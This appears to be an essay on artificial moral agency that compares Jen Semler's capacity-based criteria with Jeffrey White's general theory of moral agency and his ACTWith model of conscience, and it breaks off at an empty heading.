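# Grounding Artificial Moral Agents in a General Theory of Moral Agency

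## What is a moral agent, and what would it mean to make one?

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether older children, people with psychopathy, corporations and some animals qualify, and since the 1970s they have argued about machines too. The literature uses "artificial moral agent" both for an artificial system that is a moral agent and for one designed to behave like a moral agent, although these are very different goals.

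Some philosophers and engineers hold that making a machine moral requires a general theory of moral agency, which would explain what makes anything a moral agent and apply the same standard to humans and machines. The philosopher Jeffrey White sets out this programme most fully in *A general theory of moral agency grounding computational implementations* (2013), which offers a model of conscience, the ACTWith model, as a minimum design for a moral machine.

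### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Suppose Marvin comes home to find his house destroyed. Our moral verdict depends on what kind of thing destroyed it, which is why the philosopher Jen Semler (2025) uses a case like this in *On Artificial Moral Agency*.

On the standard view in the philosophy of action, an event is an action only if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Wind has no mental states, so a gust that flattens a house merely behaves rather than acts. Causing harm can't be enough for moral agency, because a patch of ice that trips a pedestrian causes harm and is not a moral agent.

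Suppose a toddler burned the house down while playing with a lighter. The toddler is an agent because she wanted to see the flame and did something to make it appear. But she has no idea of wrongness, so what she did was neither moral nor immoral, however bad the result. Toddlers can also follow moral rules without understanding them. Semler imagines one who shares his toys only because it gets him more playtime, and who would stop sharing as soon as hoarding them got him more.

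If an adult neighbour burned the house down on purpose, he did wrong and Marvin can blame him, because he is a moral agent. If a robot did it, we couldn't tell from the damage whether to class the robot with the wind, the toddler or the neighbour. We would need to know what moral agency consists of and whether the robot has it.

Marvin is a moral patient, an entity that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. The toddler is one too, and on most views so are many animals. People commonly assume that every moral agent must also be a moral patient. Semler leaves this open because she sees no obvious reason why something could not have duties to others while no one had duties to it. Human moral agents are also moral patients, so we have no experience with such a case, but a robot might be one.

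### Wrongdoing and blame

The term "moral agent" has several meanings, as *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) shows. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they are accountable, have duties and deserve praise and blame. Gary Watson defines moral agency in terms of acting "effectively and competently in moral matters". Nomy Arpaly doesn't define the term, but her theory of when an act earns its agent praise or blame suggests that a moral agent is anything that can earn them.

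A program that ranks hospital patients for treatment might do so competently by any standard doctors apply, yet not be the sort of thing that should be praised or held accountable. Two people could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, if one requires only competence and the other also requires accountability. In their 2020 review of the debate over artificial moral agency, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe doubted that its participants were all discussing the same thing.

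Semler's remedy is to separate two levels of moral agency. A deontic moral agent ("deontic" means concerning duty, right and wrong) is one whose acts can be morally wrong. It must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. A lion can act intentionally but lacks moral concepts, which is why we don't think it wrongs the gazelle it kills. A responsible moral agent is one whom others can rightly blame. In addition to those capacities, it needs responsiveness to moral reasons (it can see a moral consideration as a reason and change its conduct because of it) and moral understanding (it grasps why an act matters morally and how different moral reasons bear on each other).

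Older children fall between the levels. When a schoolgirl punches a classmate, we judge that she did wrong, but we don't hold her accountable as we would an adult. Semler also places Lennie from *Of Mice and Men* here, a cognitively impaired man who kills without intending to and knows, up to a point, that he has done something bad. People with psychopathy may belong here too, if they know which acts count as wrong but cannot see that as a reason to refrain, though Semler admits that the evidence on this is mixed.

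Semler rejects the view that there is one kind of moral agency and that children have some of it. She argues that responsibility comes in degrees, but being the sort of thing whose acts can be wrong does not. She also points to excuses. A man coerced into stealing a colleague's dog has still done wrong, though we don't blame him. The inference from his case to a whole class of agents who can do wrong but can never be to blame seems less secure, because he is an ordinary adult, and a critic can say that this is why the word "wrong" fits what he did. Semler replies that it would be odd if the simpler capacity depended on the more sophisticated one. Lennie's case probably supports her argument better than the dog thief's.

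The distinction matters in practice because a machine that was only a deontic moral agent could do wrong without anyone being to blame for that act. Whoever put the machine in charge might well be guilty of a different wrong.

Semler's conditions draw on one of several traditions of thought about human moral agency. Rationalist accounts, which descend from Kant, centre on reason, while sentimentalist accounts, which descend from Hume, centre on emotion. People with psychopathy have become a test case between the two because they seem to reason well enough but feel too little. Virtue-based accounts follow Aristotle and treat moral competence as a practical skill, a matter of character that people develop in different combinations and to different degrees. Reasons-responsive accounts, such as that of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, focus on whether the agent would have acted differently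 had the reasons been different. Strawsonian accounts focus on whether someone can take part in the practices built around what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, which we take towards people we blame and withhold from those we don't regard as moral agents. These accounts all agree about Marvin's neighbour but differ on marginal cases such as robots.

### Being a moral agent and acting like one

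Many people who want to build artificial moral agents are not trying to build a moral agent in any of these senses. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses the example of a driverless train that may one day have to "choose" between a track with five workers on it and a track with a child. The train's makers need to decide what it should do whether or not it has a mind. The paper therefore puts off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and aims to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen (2010) compares "artificial" here to its use in "artificial sweetener", which isn't sugar, and hopes that the oddness of the phrase "artificial moral agent" will keep users from overrating the machines.

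Semler is more cautious about the term "artificial moral agent", because if a system is called one only for behaving well, people may conclude that it can do wrong or bear responsibility, which does not follow. She sorts the literature by how it handles this gap between good behaviour and moral agency. Separatists, including Allen, use the term for something other than moral agency proper. Revisionists redefine moral agency so that software can qualify. Accommodating views, which include most of those who deny that a machine could be a moral agent, keep the traditional concept and ask whether a machine could satisfy it.

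The best-known classification of machines in this field is James Moor's. In Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the classes are these:

- An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot jockeys that race camels in Qatar, since they reduce the demand for child jockeys.
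- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor mentions cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground, and cash machines that check the balance and pay out the right sum. There are bad ones too, such as a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many sorts of situation, decide what to do, and find a reasonable way through when principles conflict. Moor had only fictional examples, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
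- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (its states are about things, as a belief is about the weather) and free will. The example is a normal adult human.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that one machine can belong to several classes of ethical agent and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. He advised engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents, because implicit ones are not enough and full ones may never exist.

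Semler objects that nothing below Moor's full ethical agent is a moral agent, because Moor's definitions of those lower classes don't require mental states, and there is no action without mental states. Semler is right if "agent" has its meaning from the philosophy of action. Moor used the word more loosely, to sort machines by how much ethics their makers had put into them. The scheme has lasted for that purpose, and Czyszczoń (2025) tested it against the European Union's AI Act.

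Moor reserves consciousness for full ethical agents, but the word is ambiguous. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with felt pain. A state is access conscious if the information in it is available to the rest of the system for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. Someone who touches a hot stove normally has both kinds of consciousness. The burn hurts, and they can use the information that the stove is hot to pull their hand away and to be careful next time. Philosophers imagine a "zombie", a functional duplicate of a human that would scream and pull its hand back just the same but would feel nothing, and so would have only access consciousness. Semler thinks moral agency plainly requires access consciousness but does not require phenomenal consciousness. Many people who deny that machines can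 be moral agents do so because they think machines feel nothing.

### Three ways to build one

Wendell Wallach (2007) observes in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that the designer of a simple system, such as a cash machine, can foresee every situation and program the acceptable response to each. Wallach calls this operational morality. As machines work more freely and in more varied settings, designers can no longer list the cases in advance, and the machine needs some capacity of its own to assess them. This capacity is called functional morality, and there are broadly three ways to try to build it.

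In top-down design, an explicit ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Asimov's laws, governs the machine's choices. People can read the machine's commitments and use the rules to explain its decisions afterwards. But it is hard to write rules that are unambiguous in every situation, and some would require the machine to gather and process more information than anyone could. A strict utilitarian robot would have to trace the consequences of its acts without end, a problem Allen calls a "computational black hole".

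In bottom-up design, the machine acquires its responses through learning, something like a child's development, or simulated evolution, rather than being given rules. Such a system can cope with situations nobody planned for. But Allen says that once the system grows complex, it is often unclear why it did what it did. Wallach adds that it is also unclear what goal to set for it.

Hybrid design combines the two. In Allen's version, training gives the robot quick, generally sound reactions, and the robot checks the results against principles afterward. For example, we want a robot that mostly follows the rule "never borrow a tool without asking" but can tell when it should not, which requires a trained sensitivity to context. If it later turns out that the borrowing hurt someone, the robot should retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Allen conceded in 2010 that this might be where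 the project slides into science fiction.

### From Versenyi to language models

The idea of a duty to build moral robots is older than any serious attempt to build one. In 1974 Laszlo Versenyi argued, in a passage that White quotes, that if we have the talent to construct moral robots, failing to do so neglects one of our natural gifts, which Kant's ethics forbids. Allen recalls that a leading figure in artificial intelligence later listed making a machine behave ethically among the topics on which philosophers could help. Allen took it up with the ethicist Gary Varner, asking at first whether anyone could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham. The paper they published with Jason Zinser in 2000 introduced the phrase "artificial moral agents", according to Wallach. It also proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine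 did and tries to pick out the machine. The machine fails if the judge does better than chance. The three recognized that behaving no worse than humans may be too low a standard.

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave a revisionist definition of moral agency, based on features an observer can find in software, with no mention of a mind. The following year, Allen, Smit and Wallach devoted a paper, *Artificial Morality*, to the scheme of top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design. Moor's four classes appeared in 2006, Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in 2009, and White's chapter in December 2013.

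None of these authors was writing about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Since 2022, developers have trained such models on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic introduced that year, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles and rewrites them, and further training favours the answers that fit the list better. The older labels don't fit this method well. Anyone can read the principles, as in top-down design, but they affect the model's behaviour only through learning, and no code looks them up when the model answers.

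## Why look for a general theory before building the machine?

Moor, whose four classes of ethical agent run from digital watches to human adults, also proposed a test for robots. If a robot could justify its decisions in some area of ethics as persuasively as good human decision makers do, Moor thought we could infer that it was competent in that area. White thinks this test is premature because it compares robots with humans, and nobody has described human moral agency in terms that could apply to a robot. White also asks whether some people belong in Moor's lower classes. A clerk who has always followed the rulebook at work and never wondered whether the rules are right looks a lot like an implicit ethical agent. We would need to know why the clerk belongs in the top class before we could explain why a robot doesn't.

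White doesn't number the steps of the argument, but it amounts to this:

1. We decide whether a machine is a moral agent by comparing it with human moral agents.
2. The comparison is sound only if we can describe human moral agency in terms that also apply to machines.
3. Nobody has yet described it in such terms.
4. So a general theory of moral agency has to come before the moral machine.

White's general theory is an account of what a moral agent is and how it works, not a moral theory such as utilitarianism. In *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, White (2010) disagreed with designers who begin by choosing a moral framework to install. He would specify the agent's architecture and then see what moral framework arises when it runs, so the general theory has to come first.

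The argument has a gap, because its premises are about judging a machine and its conclusion is about building one. Someone might produce a moral machine by luck or by training, and need the theory only afterwards, to recognise what they had made. Parents raise moral agents without a theory of moral agency, although they start with a child who is already equipped to become a moral agent.

To close the gap, White needs to add that nobody can deliberately build what they cannot specify. He says something like this in reply to Eric Dietrich, who proposed that we build robots that implement "our best moral theories" and let them replace us. White calls the proposal premature because we can't create a morally superior being until we can say what moral superiority is. This is convincing if a programmer has to write the morality in by hand, but less so for machines that learn. Engineers have long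 trained programs to recognise faces without being able to write down how people do it.

White also concedes, near the end of the chapter, that the only way to test the ACTWith model is to build it, so the theory is a hypothesis until then. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes a similar process, in which philosophers' theories and attempts to run them on computers correct each other. The article quotes Ronald de Sousa's description of much philosophy as "intellectual tennis without a net", and a working program provides some of the missing constraint. I would therefore weaken the conclusion to say that we need a general theory before we are entitled to call a machine a moral agent, but not necessarily before we start building.

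### The human standard and the thermostat

White also supports the argument by claiming that "the human standard is the only standard that we have". He thinks the recipe for human morality is fairly straightforward: autonomy, compassion, and a tension between self-sufficiency and dependence on others. In his view, we would find it hard to construct an alien alternative and even harder to justify calling it moral.

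White also has practical reasons for wanting machines to resemble human agents. People already treat machines as if they had beliefs and intentions, and some people once even kept rocks as pets. A machine that had the capacities people assume it has would fit more easily into human society. White also thinks a machine could recognise the significance of what humans do only if it had a similar sort of agency.

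The other claim is that a moral machine would have to produce its own principles, or at least be able to test the ones we gave it against experience and change them. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at that temperature, but it can't judge whether 20 degrees is a good temperature. White says that if we distil principles from human life and attach them to a machine that works quite differently, we get only "a very complicated thermostat". Rules conflict once the environment is complicated enough. When no rule applies, a person can still act on limited experience, but a machine with only rules may apply the wrong one or do nothing.

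White adds that designers often start from simplified versions of the moral theories they want to use. His example is Allen and colleagues' objection that a utilitarian machine would have to calculate endlessly. John Stuart Mill had already answered a similar objection in the nineteenth century, writing that people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn how actions tend to turn out. White takes Mill to be advising us to follow inherited rules until they stop giving good results, which a hybrid machine should be able to do.

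The thermostat claim is a good objection to purely top-down design, but Wallach and Allen also expected sophisticated moral machines to be hybrids. The claim gives less support to human likeness than White suggests, because a machine could test and revise its principles without being built like a person. The need for revisable principles and the need for human likeness therefore require separate arguments.

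### White's dispute with Bostrom

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against expecting artificial minds to resemble ours. He was writing about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. White disputes three of his claims.

Bostrom says an artificial mind may have a cognitive architecture quite unlike a human one. White answers that the ACTWith model is human-like, since it draws on research into both human and artificial minds. But this shows only that someone could design a human-like artificial mind, which Bostrom doesn't deny.

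Bostrom also says that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. White replies that every natural agent seeks comfortable, low-energy situations, so if making paperclips led to such a situation for some machine, its goal would be less arbitrary than it looks. This reply seems weak to me, because even if we learned why the machine had that goal, it would still have it.

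Finally, Bostrom says that artificial minds are easy to copy because they are software. White objects that a moral agent has to occupy a unique situation in the world, which it can compare with the situations of others. That may show that two copies would soon become different agents, but not that copying is impossible.

White and Bostrom disagree less than these exchanges suggest. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by, but argues that a superb planner might lack the faculty this requires. The paperclip maker is therefore a counterexample to the idea that intelligent minds must be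 like ours, but it leaves open whether the minds of moral agents must be. White concedes in the same footnote that moral agency is not Bostrom's subject.

They still disagree about design. Bostrom wants a superintelligence to have an explicit top goal of friendliness. He argues that a machine with this goal would have reason to keep it, just as someone who cares about you wants to go on caring about you. He leaves open how to define friendliness, and even suggests asking the machine to help work out what we mean by it, but he wants the goal itself to stay fixed. In White's view, a machine that can't question its highest principle is a thermostat. Bostrom is concerned with safety and White with moral agency, so both could be right. In that case, designers may have to choose between a machine that can revise its deepest principles and one they can rely on to keep them.

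### Three ways to relate the two theories

Whether White's theory has to come first also depends on what people mean by "artificial moral agent". Semler's three groups of views (separatist, revisionist and accommodating) differ on this.

Separatists, such as Wallach, Allen, Moor and Bertram Malle, don't aim at moral agency proper. Malle, for example, would build the capacities for moral competence into machines and leave aside whether the result is a moral agent. Separatists can therefore start work before anyone has settled what a mind is, but their use of the term "moral agency" creates confusion. Besides the risk that people will overrate the machines, Semler worries that people will talk past each other and come away with a wrong idea of moral agency itself.

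The revisionists redefine moral agency. Floridi and Sanders count a system as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at the right level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features we use to describe it. Miller and Larson put human moral agents at one end of a continuum and artefacts such as speed bumps at the other, though they don't call a speed bump a moral agent.

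The revisionists provide the description White's second premise requires, one that applies to humans and machines alike. But it would hardly satisfy White, who wants a full ethical agent. His premise must therefore also require the common terms to capture whatever makes a human being a moral agent. Semler similarly complains that revisionists often fail to explain why the concept needs revising, or why better technology should bring an artefact any closer to us morally. Borrowing an image from Hubert Dreyfus, she compares relying on better technology to trying to reach the moon by learning to climb taller trees.

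Philosophers who take an accommodating view keep the traditional concept of moral agency but disagree about whether a machine could satisfy it. Carissa Véliz says no because machines lack sentience, and Deborah Johnson says no because they lack mental states. Christian List argues that an AI system organised in the right way could meet the conditions that groups such as corporations meet. The advantage of these views is that if a machine satisfied the concept, we would know that it could do wrong and perhaps deserve blame. The disadvantage is that they depend on disputed questions about mind, action, responsibility and consciousness, so two people who share a definition of moral agency may still reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

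White's view is accommodating because he keeps the full ethical agent as the goal and proposes to build one. Semler calls her own account mainly accommodating, but she makes some revisions to clarify the concept rather than so that machines qualify.

### Can an engineer do without the theory?

Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, say that the initial goals of machine ethics are practical. In a restricted setting, a functionally moral machine, meaning one that can assess new cases for itself, may not need emotions, empathy or an understanding of other minds. A machine that deals with people socially will need many of these capacities.

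Engineers can sometimes avoid the moral problem altogether. In a review of *Moral Machines*, the philosopher Peter Danielson points out that a lift is a robot train that never has to choose between killing one person and killing five, because its shaft keeps people off the track. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots does need rules, but Arkin takes them from the international law of war, so he avoids the disputes between general ethical theories.

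White is unimpressed by projects that aim at anything less than a true moral agent. He says that setting out to construct an artificial moral agent and settling for less sounds like setting out to bake a cake and ending up with an omelette. But Wallach and Allen never set out to build a true moral agent. If "artificial moral agent" is a misleading name for what they want to build, they should change the name.

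White has a better objection to Allen and colleagues' suggestion that it may be acceptable to make a machine incapable of moral failure. He doubts that something that can't make a moral mistake could judge whether anyone's action was moral, and compares such a machine to "a pet rock that walks". That is a plausible claim about moral agency, but it gives the makers of a lift no reason to make it capable of moral failure.

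A machine's reliability becomes harder to establish as it faces a wider range of situations. Semler imagines an oracle that has a strong record of right decisions but follows no pattern or method that anyone can discern. She thinks even a strict utilitarian, who cares only about results, might hesitate to rely on it. To be confident about its next decision, we would want to know that it can pick out the morally relevant features of a case and weigh the options accordingly.

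An engineer can have good reason to find out how a particular machine reaches its decisions without yet needing a general theory of moral agency. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled account of how the drugs work, because patients are similar enough for past results to be a guide. An engineer whose machine meets the same few kinds of case every day can rely on past results in a similar way. But if new cases differ from the old ones in ways nobody has listed, past results are a much weaker guide, and some account of what moral competence involves becomes useful.

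Even then, the engineer might study capacities one at a time, as Malle suggests, and never ask whether they add up to a moral agent. Semler replies that some consequences may follow only from a combination of capacities. Several together might make a machine responsible for what it does, even if no single one would. So the engineer can set the general theory aside until someone proposes to blame the machine, or to give it a role that we reserve for those we can blame.

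### Humans as evidence and humans as a blueprint

Semler agrees with White that ordinary adult humans are our only uncontroversial example of moral agents, and that a theory that left them out would be wrong. But she sees three dangers in using them as the template.

We may assume that every moral agent needs the features that are enough to make humans moral agents, such as self-consciousness and the ability to think about one's own thinking. We may also confuse moral agency with things that merely accompany it in humans. People who can do wrong generally feel guilt as well, but that doesn't make guilt part of being able to do wrong. Finally, we may assume that there is only one kind of moral agent, or only one way to become one, when there could be several, including some that are not biological.

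White's recipe is open to all three charges. Compassion is prominent in the people we admire, but White would need to show that nothing could act for moral reasons without it, and that no other architecture could serve the same function.

Danielson goes further than Semler and suggests a different model, the dog. We already have moral relations with dogs, which we trust to follow some rules under some temptations while their owners remain responsible for them. He expects this experience to be more useful for the foreseeable future than the full human model. White could answer that we call dogs lesser moral agents only because we measure them against ourselves, and I think that answer works. Dogs show that we can live with moral agents, or near enough, that are not built on the full human model, but they don't give us a second measure of full moral agency.

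So White's claim is about half right. Humans are the evidence that any theory of moral agency has to fit, but it doesn't follow that the machine should be modeled on them.

White does have an argument for the blueprint that avoids Semler's warnings. He says that moral rules developed around beings with our bodies and needs, so we can't expect them to suit a being with a very different body. Danielson agrees that the rules may change. A human soldier can appeal to a right of self-defence when threatening or killing a non-combatant, but a robot can't, because it is expendable. White and Danielson start from much the same observation, but White concludes that we should build machines like us, and Danielson that we should write them different rules. Danielson's course is surely easier for a robot with one job. White may be right that a machine meant to share human moral life in general would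 have to be like us to understand us, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Likeness to humans might also matter for something other than moral agency. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler supposes that developers build machines that meet all the standard criteria for moral agency but have no phenomenal consciousness. She argues that such machines would still differ from us in their moral status and emotional lives, and that this gives us grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions, even if the machines are moral agents.

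### Semler's alternative: begin with the capacities

Semler introduces her method with an extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, but whose inner workings scientists can't yet explain. Some of us would focus on TJ's similarities to us and others on the differences, and our intuitions about whether TJ is a moral agent would conflict. To settle the question, we would need to know which capacities moral agency requires and whether TJ has them; what TJ is made of wouldn't matter in itself.

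Her approach is criteria-based, because it defines moral agency by an entity's capacities rather than by our relationship to it or our decision to admit it. It is also broadly functionalist, in that it identifies a capacity by what it does and allows different materials to do it. A criterion has to be relevant to moral agency, which rules out having two eyes. It can't exclude a species without a good reason, which rules out being human. There must also be some possible way to test for it.

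The testing requirement is the most contentious. Semler requires only that a test be possible. She doesn't claim that good tests already exist or assume that a moral Turing test would be one. Someone might object that moral agency has an essential ingredient that no test could detect. Semler admits that we then couldn't use her method to determine whether TJ is a moral agent, but replies that any other method would fail too. Her reply is fair and gives a reason to use the method, but it isn't evidence that the ingredient doesn't exist.

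Semler applied the method in her 2025 paper on consciousness. She argued that an entity without phenomenal consciousness could have all four capacities she requires of a responsible moral agent.

The method avoids a problem in White's own position. In 2010 White held that we should regard an artificial agent as moral only if it satisfies people's "untutored intuitions" about moral action. But those intuitions conflict over TJ, and the 2013 chapter cites the pet rock as an extreme case of people seeing a partner where there was none. If White wants a general theory to correct such intuitions, he can't also make them the final test.

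Semler's method also faces a difficulty. White (2013), in *Models of Moral Cognition*, recounts an argument by the philosopher Stephen Stich that moral philosophers had been searching for definitions that do not exist. They assumed that each moral concept has conditions that are individually necessary and together sufficient, and they tested proposed definitions against what we would say about particular cases. Stich suggested that people may instead store their moral knowledge as examples and stories. If so, there may be no list of criteria for moral agency to find.

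Semler can reply that how people store a concept doesn't settle what the concept applies to. People recognised gold by its look and weight long before chemists could say what gold is. Examples also help least with things unlike anything we have met before, such as TJ or a robot. White himself says that how well examples work in novel situations is a further problem. But chemists could examine gold directly, whereas Semler chooses her criteria partly by consulting our judgments about toddlers, lions and schoolgirls. Stich's doubt about that procedure remains, and is a reason to treat any particular list of capacities as provisional.

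Semler agrees with White that humans are the starting point and that we need an account of moral agency that applies to both humans and machines. White's third premise is less secure than it was in 2013, because Semler has since offered at least the core of such an account, though she doesn't claim it is complete. White wants the account to describe the mechanism that makes humans moral, in enough detail for someone to build it, whereas Semler wants it to describe the capacities that any mechanism would have to provide. An engineer with Semler's list would know what to test for but would have little idea how to build a machine that passes. White's ACTWith model is an attempt to supply that design.

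## How does the ACTWith model turn conscience into a mechanism?

ACTWith stands for "As-if Coming-to-Terms-With". White presents it as a model of conscience because he thinks designers who borrowed from Mill and Kant left conscience out. Mill wrote that people who want to violate their own standard of right must break through a "mass of feeling", and will probably feel it afterwards as remorse. A machine that only adds up consequences has no such feeling to break through.

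White argues that conscience must be more than a voice that warns us against doing wrong, which is how we usually picture it. To object to one plan and let another pass, it has to be involved in all the processes by which the agent thinks of plans and foresees where they lead. He therefore treats it as the steering mechanism of the whole agent.

### Comparing situations

White uses "situation" to mean an agent and its environment taken together, as the agent experiences them. He splits the word "conscience" into "con-", meaning together, and "-science", which he takes to mean the field or scene someone is in, as a chemist is in the midst of chemistry. On this reading, conscience brings situations together and compares them. The definition can stand without this etymology, which is doubtful because the Latin *conscientia* meant knowledge shared with others or with oneself, and "science" and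 "scene" have unrelated roots.

An agent can compare its present situation with one it remembers, one it might bring about, or one that somebody else is in. The process is the same in each case, which is how White hopes to get from prudence to morality. White's *Models of Moral Cognition* compares this process to the way an inchworm moves, keeping its back end in place while its front end reaches out to feel the next spot.

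Discomfort requires a second situation to compare with the current one. White, for example, keeps the television remote beside him and is annoyed when he loses it and has to cross the room. Before he had used a remote, he crossed the room to change the channel without discomfort.

### Energy as the common measure

Humans and machines need a common measure to evaluate situations in the same way, and White proposes energy. All organisms have to keep themselves working as their surroundings change, as we do when we keep our body temperature steady. Biologists call this homeostasis, and White regards conscience as an extension of it. A situation is good for an agent if the agent can easily meet its needs there, and bad if it can't.

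White describes soldiers who carry their equipment up a steep hill to gain the high ground. The climb takes a lot of energy, and they gain mostly information rather than calories. That information makes it easier to hold the field or advance, so the climb is worthwhile if it saves them more energy than it uses.

Morality becomes relevant when the agent's actions affect others. White says that it is never good to put another agent in a situation where it can't live easily, and certainly bad to put it where it can't survive. This doesn't follow from what came before, because even if comfort is good for each of us, I may still ask why yours should matter to me, and the rest of the model has to provide a reason.

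The measure itself is also a problem. One of White's examples of conscience is Socrates, who risked his life by refusing to help arrest Leon of Salamis, whom the rulers of Athens wanted to execute. Given that risk, obeying looks like the low-energy choice. White argues that, just before we act, we compare the person we are about to become with our ideal of ourselves, and conscience rejects that person if they fall short. This is a plausible account of Socrates, but it requires the measure to include how far we fall short of an ideal, and White gives no way to convert that into energy. He admits that the conversion is more complex for humans and leaves the details to an unpublished book.

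### The spring

White uses the image of a spring to explain how a comparison leads to action. One end is fixed at A, the agent's actual situation, and the other at B, a situation the agent could bring about. The tension in the spring is the felt difference between the discomfort of A and the expected comfort of B, and it moves the agent from A to B. White rewrites "intention" as "intension", or internal tension. An agent can make mistakes by comparing the two situations inaccurately or overlooking something that matters.

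A real spring pulls equally on both ends, so the direction has to come from the agent's evaluation: the agent goes to B because it judges B better. This explanation works well enough when both situations are the agent's own, but it is less clear what happens when B is the situation of someone worse off. If the tension always drew us towards the better situation, seeing a freezing man would only make us glad to be where we are.

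White answers that a compassionate agent takes the other person's situation as its own and so feels that person's need to get out of it. This requires two springs. One runs from my situation to the freezing man's, and its tension measures how much worse off he is. The other runs from his situation to a better one for him, and only that one motivates me to help. White describes both effects but doesn't clearly separate them.

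### Two operations, each open or closed

The model has two operations. In the "as-if" operation, the agent feels a situation out as if it were in that situation. In the "coming to terms with" operation, the agent defines the situation in terms of what it has felt. White assigns the first to a lower, affective level of the mind and the second to an upper, rational level. Each can be open or closed. In his notation the affective state comes first, so "o/c" means that feeling is open and understanding is closed.

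White compares this to a clam, which opens to let in water and food and then closes. White says open operations let information in and closed ones process it. But in the ACTWith chapter, "closed" also means shutting something out, since an agent whose feeling is closed lacks compassion. A clam's shell does both jobs, but shutting information out is different from processing it, and the difference matters once the modes form a cycle.

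White says that brain research on mirroring inspired the open settings, and research on disgust, which makes us recoil, inspired the closed ones. In mirroring, some of the same brain systems respond when we do or feel something and when we see someone else do or feel it.

These two sources are less opposed than the model implies. A 2003 study by Bruno Wicker and colleagues, which White lists in his references, found that feeling disgust and seeing it on someone else's face activate the same part of the brain. So we mirror disgust too. White also says that the model makes sense of the finding that easily disgusted people judge others more harshly, but any theory in which disgust affects our judgment would make sense of it too. The research makes it reasonable to include something like opening and closing in a model of conscience, but it doesn't show that conscience has these four modes.

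### Four characters and one cycle

The model has two operations with two settings each, which gives four modes. White introduces each mode by describing a person stuck in it, then arranges the modes in a cycle.

| Mode | Feeling | Understanding | A person stuck in this mode | What the mode does in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o/c | open | closed | Sympathetic, but sees others only in the light of past experience | Feels out the situation |
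| o/o | open | open | A saint | Finds out what the situation is like for the person in it |
| c/o | closed | open | Unfeeling, but willing to listen to an explanation | Accepts the new understanding and compares the two situations |
| c/c | closed | closed | Selfish, arrogant, even psychopathic | Reflects, then acts or starts again |

White illustrates the difference between o/c and c/o with two imagined policemen. The o/c policeman lets lawbreakers go if they meant no harm. The c/o policeman dutifully writes down what they tell him but shows no mercy, because the law is the law.

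White admits that nobody is stuck in one mode. People differ in how much time and effort they give to each, and they may use different modes in different situations. White points out that someone can be o/o towards his own prospects and c/c towards everyone else's.

A normal agent cycles through o/c, o/o, c/o and c/c. White calls this cycle "the beating heart of conscience". Feeling opens before understanding and also closes before it, which fits White's description of the model as bottom-up.

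So c/o and c/c are defects as permanent characters, but the cycle needs them. An agent has to close long enough to act, and one that stayed in o/o would keep absorbing other people's troubles without ever doing anything about them.

The two meanings of "closed" explain how the same mode can be both a defect and a necessary step. The psychopath has shut the other person out and has nothing to process, while the compassionate agent closes only after taking in what it needs. To tell whether an agent in c/c is about to help someone or never noticed them, we also need to know what it did in the earlier steps.

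### The man on the grate

In White's main example, a man walking down an icy city street comes across a sick man in rags sitting over a steaming manhole cover. The steam is the sick man's only source of heat, but it soaks him and freezes in his beard. He has sores on his lips, and his feet are bloody inside torn boots.

In the open version, the passer-by may first have to overcome his disgust. He then goes through the cycle:

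1. In o/c, he feels what it must be like to sit there, but only in terms of his own past experience.
2. In o/o, he tries to understand the situation from the sick man's point of view. He looks for clues to the man's condition, or simply asks him.
3. In c/o, he experiences the situation as if it were his own and draws conclusions from it. He feels how different it is from his actual situation, and may count his blessings.
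4. In c/c, he thinks over what he has learned. He may go round again to understand more, or he may act, perhaps by giving the man something, and walk on.

The experience changes what the passer-by brings to the next such meeting. White thinks that agents gradually make themselves better or worse people in this way, and that this is the kind of free will conscience gives us. We have some control over who we become, even though we can't do just anything at any moment.

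In the closed version, the passer-by recoils in disgust and keeps walking. His cycle continues, but it deals with his own past and future situations, such as a trip to Disney World or a meal with his mistress. White says that, strictly speaking, everyone has a conscience, and that this man's works only for himself. White compares him to Scrooge, who feels no obligation to other people because he treats their situations as if they didn't exist.

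The model leaves unclear why one passer-by opens and the other closes. White attributes the difference mostly to habit, and he says that making a habit of opening to others is the first step towards becoming a conscientious agent. But a new machine has no habits, so its designer would have to decide when it opens, and that decision would settle much of its moral character before the cycle first ran.

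### A worked example

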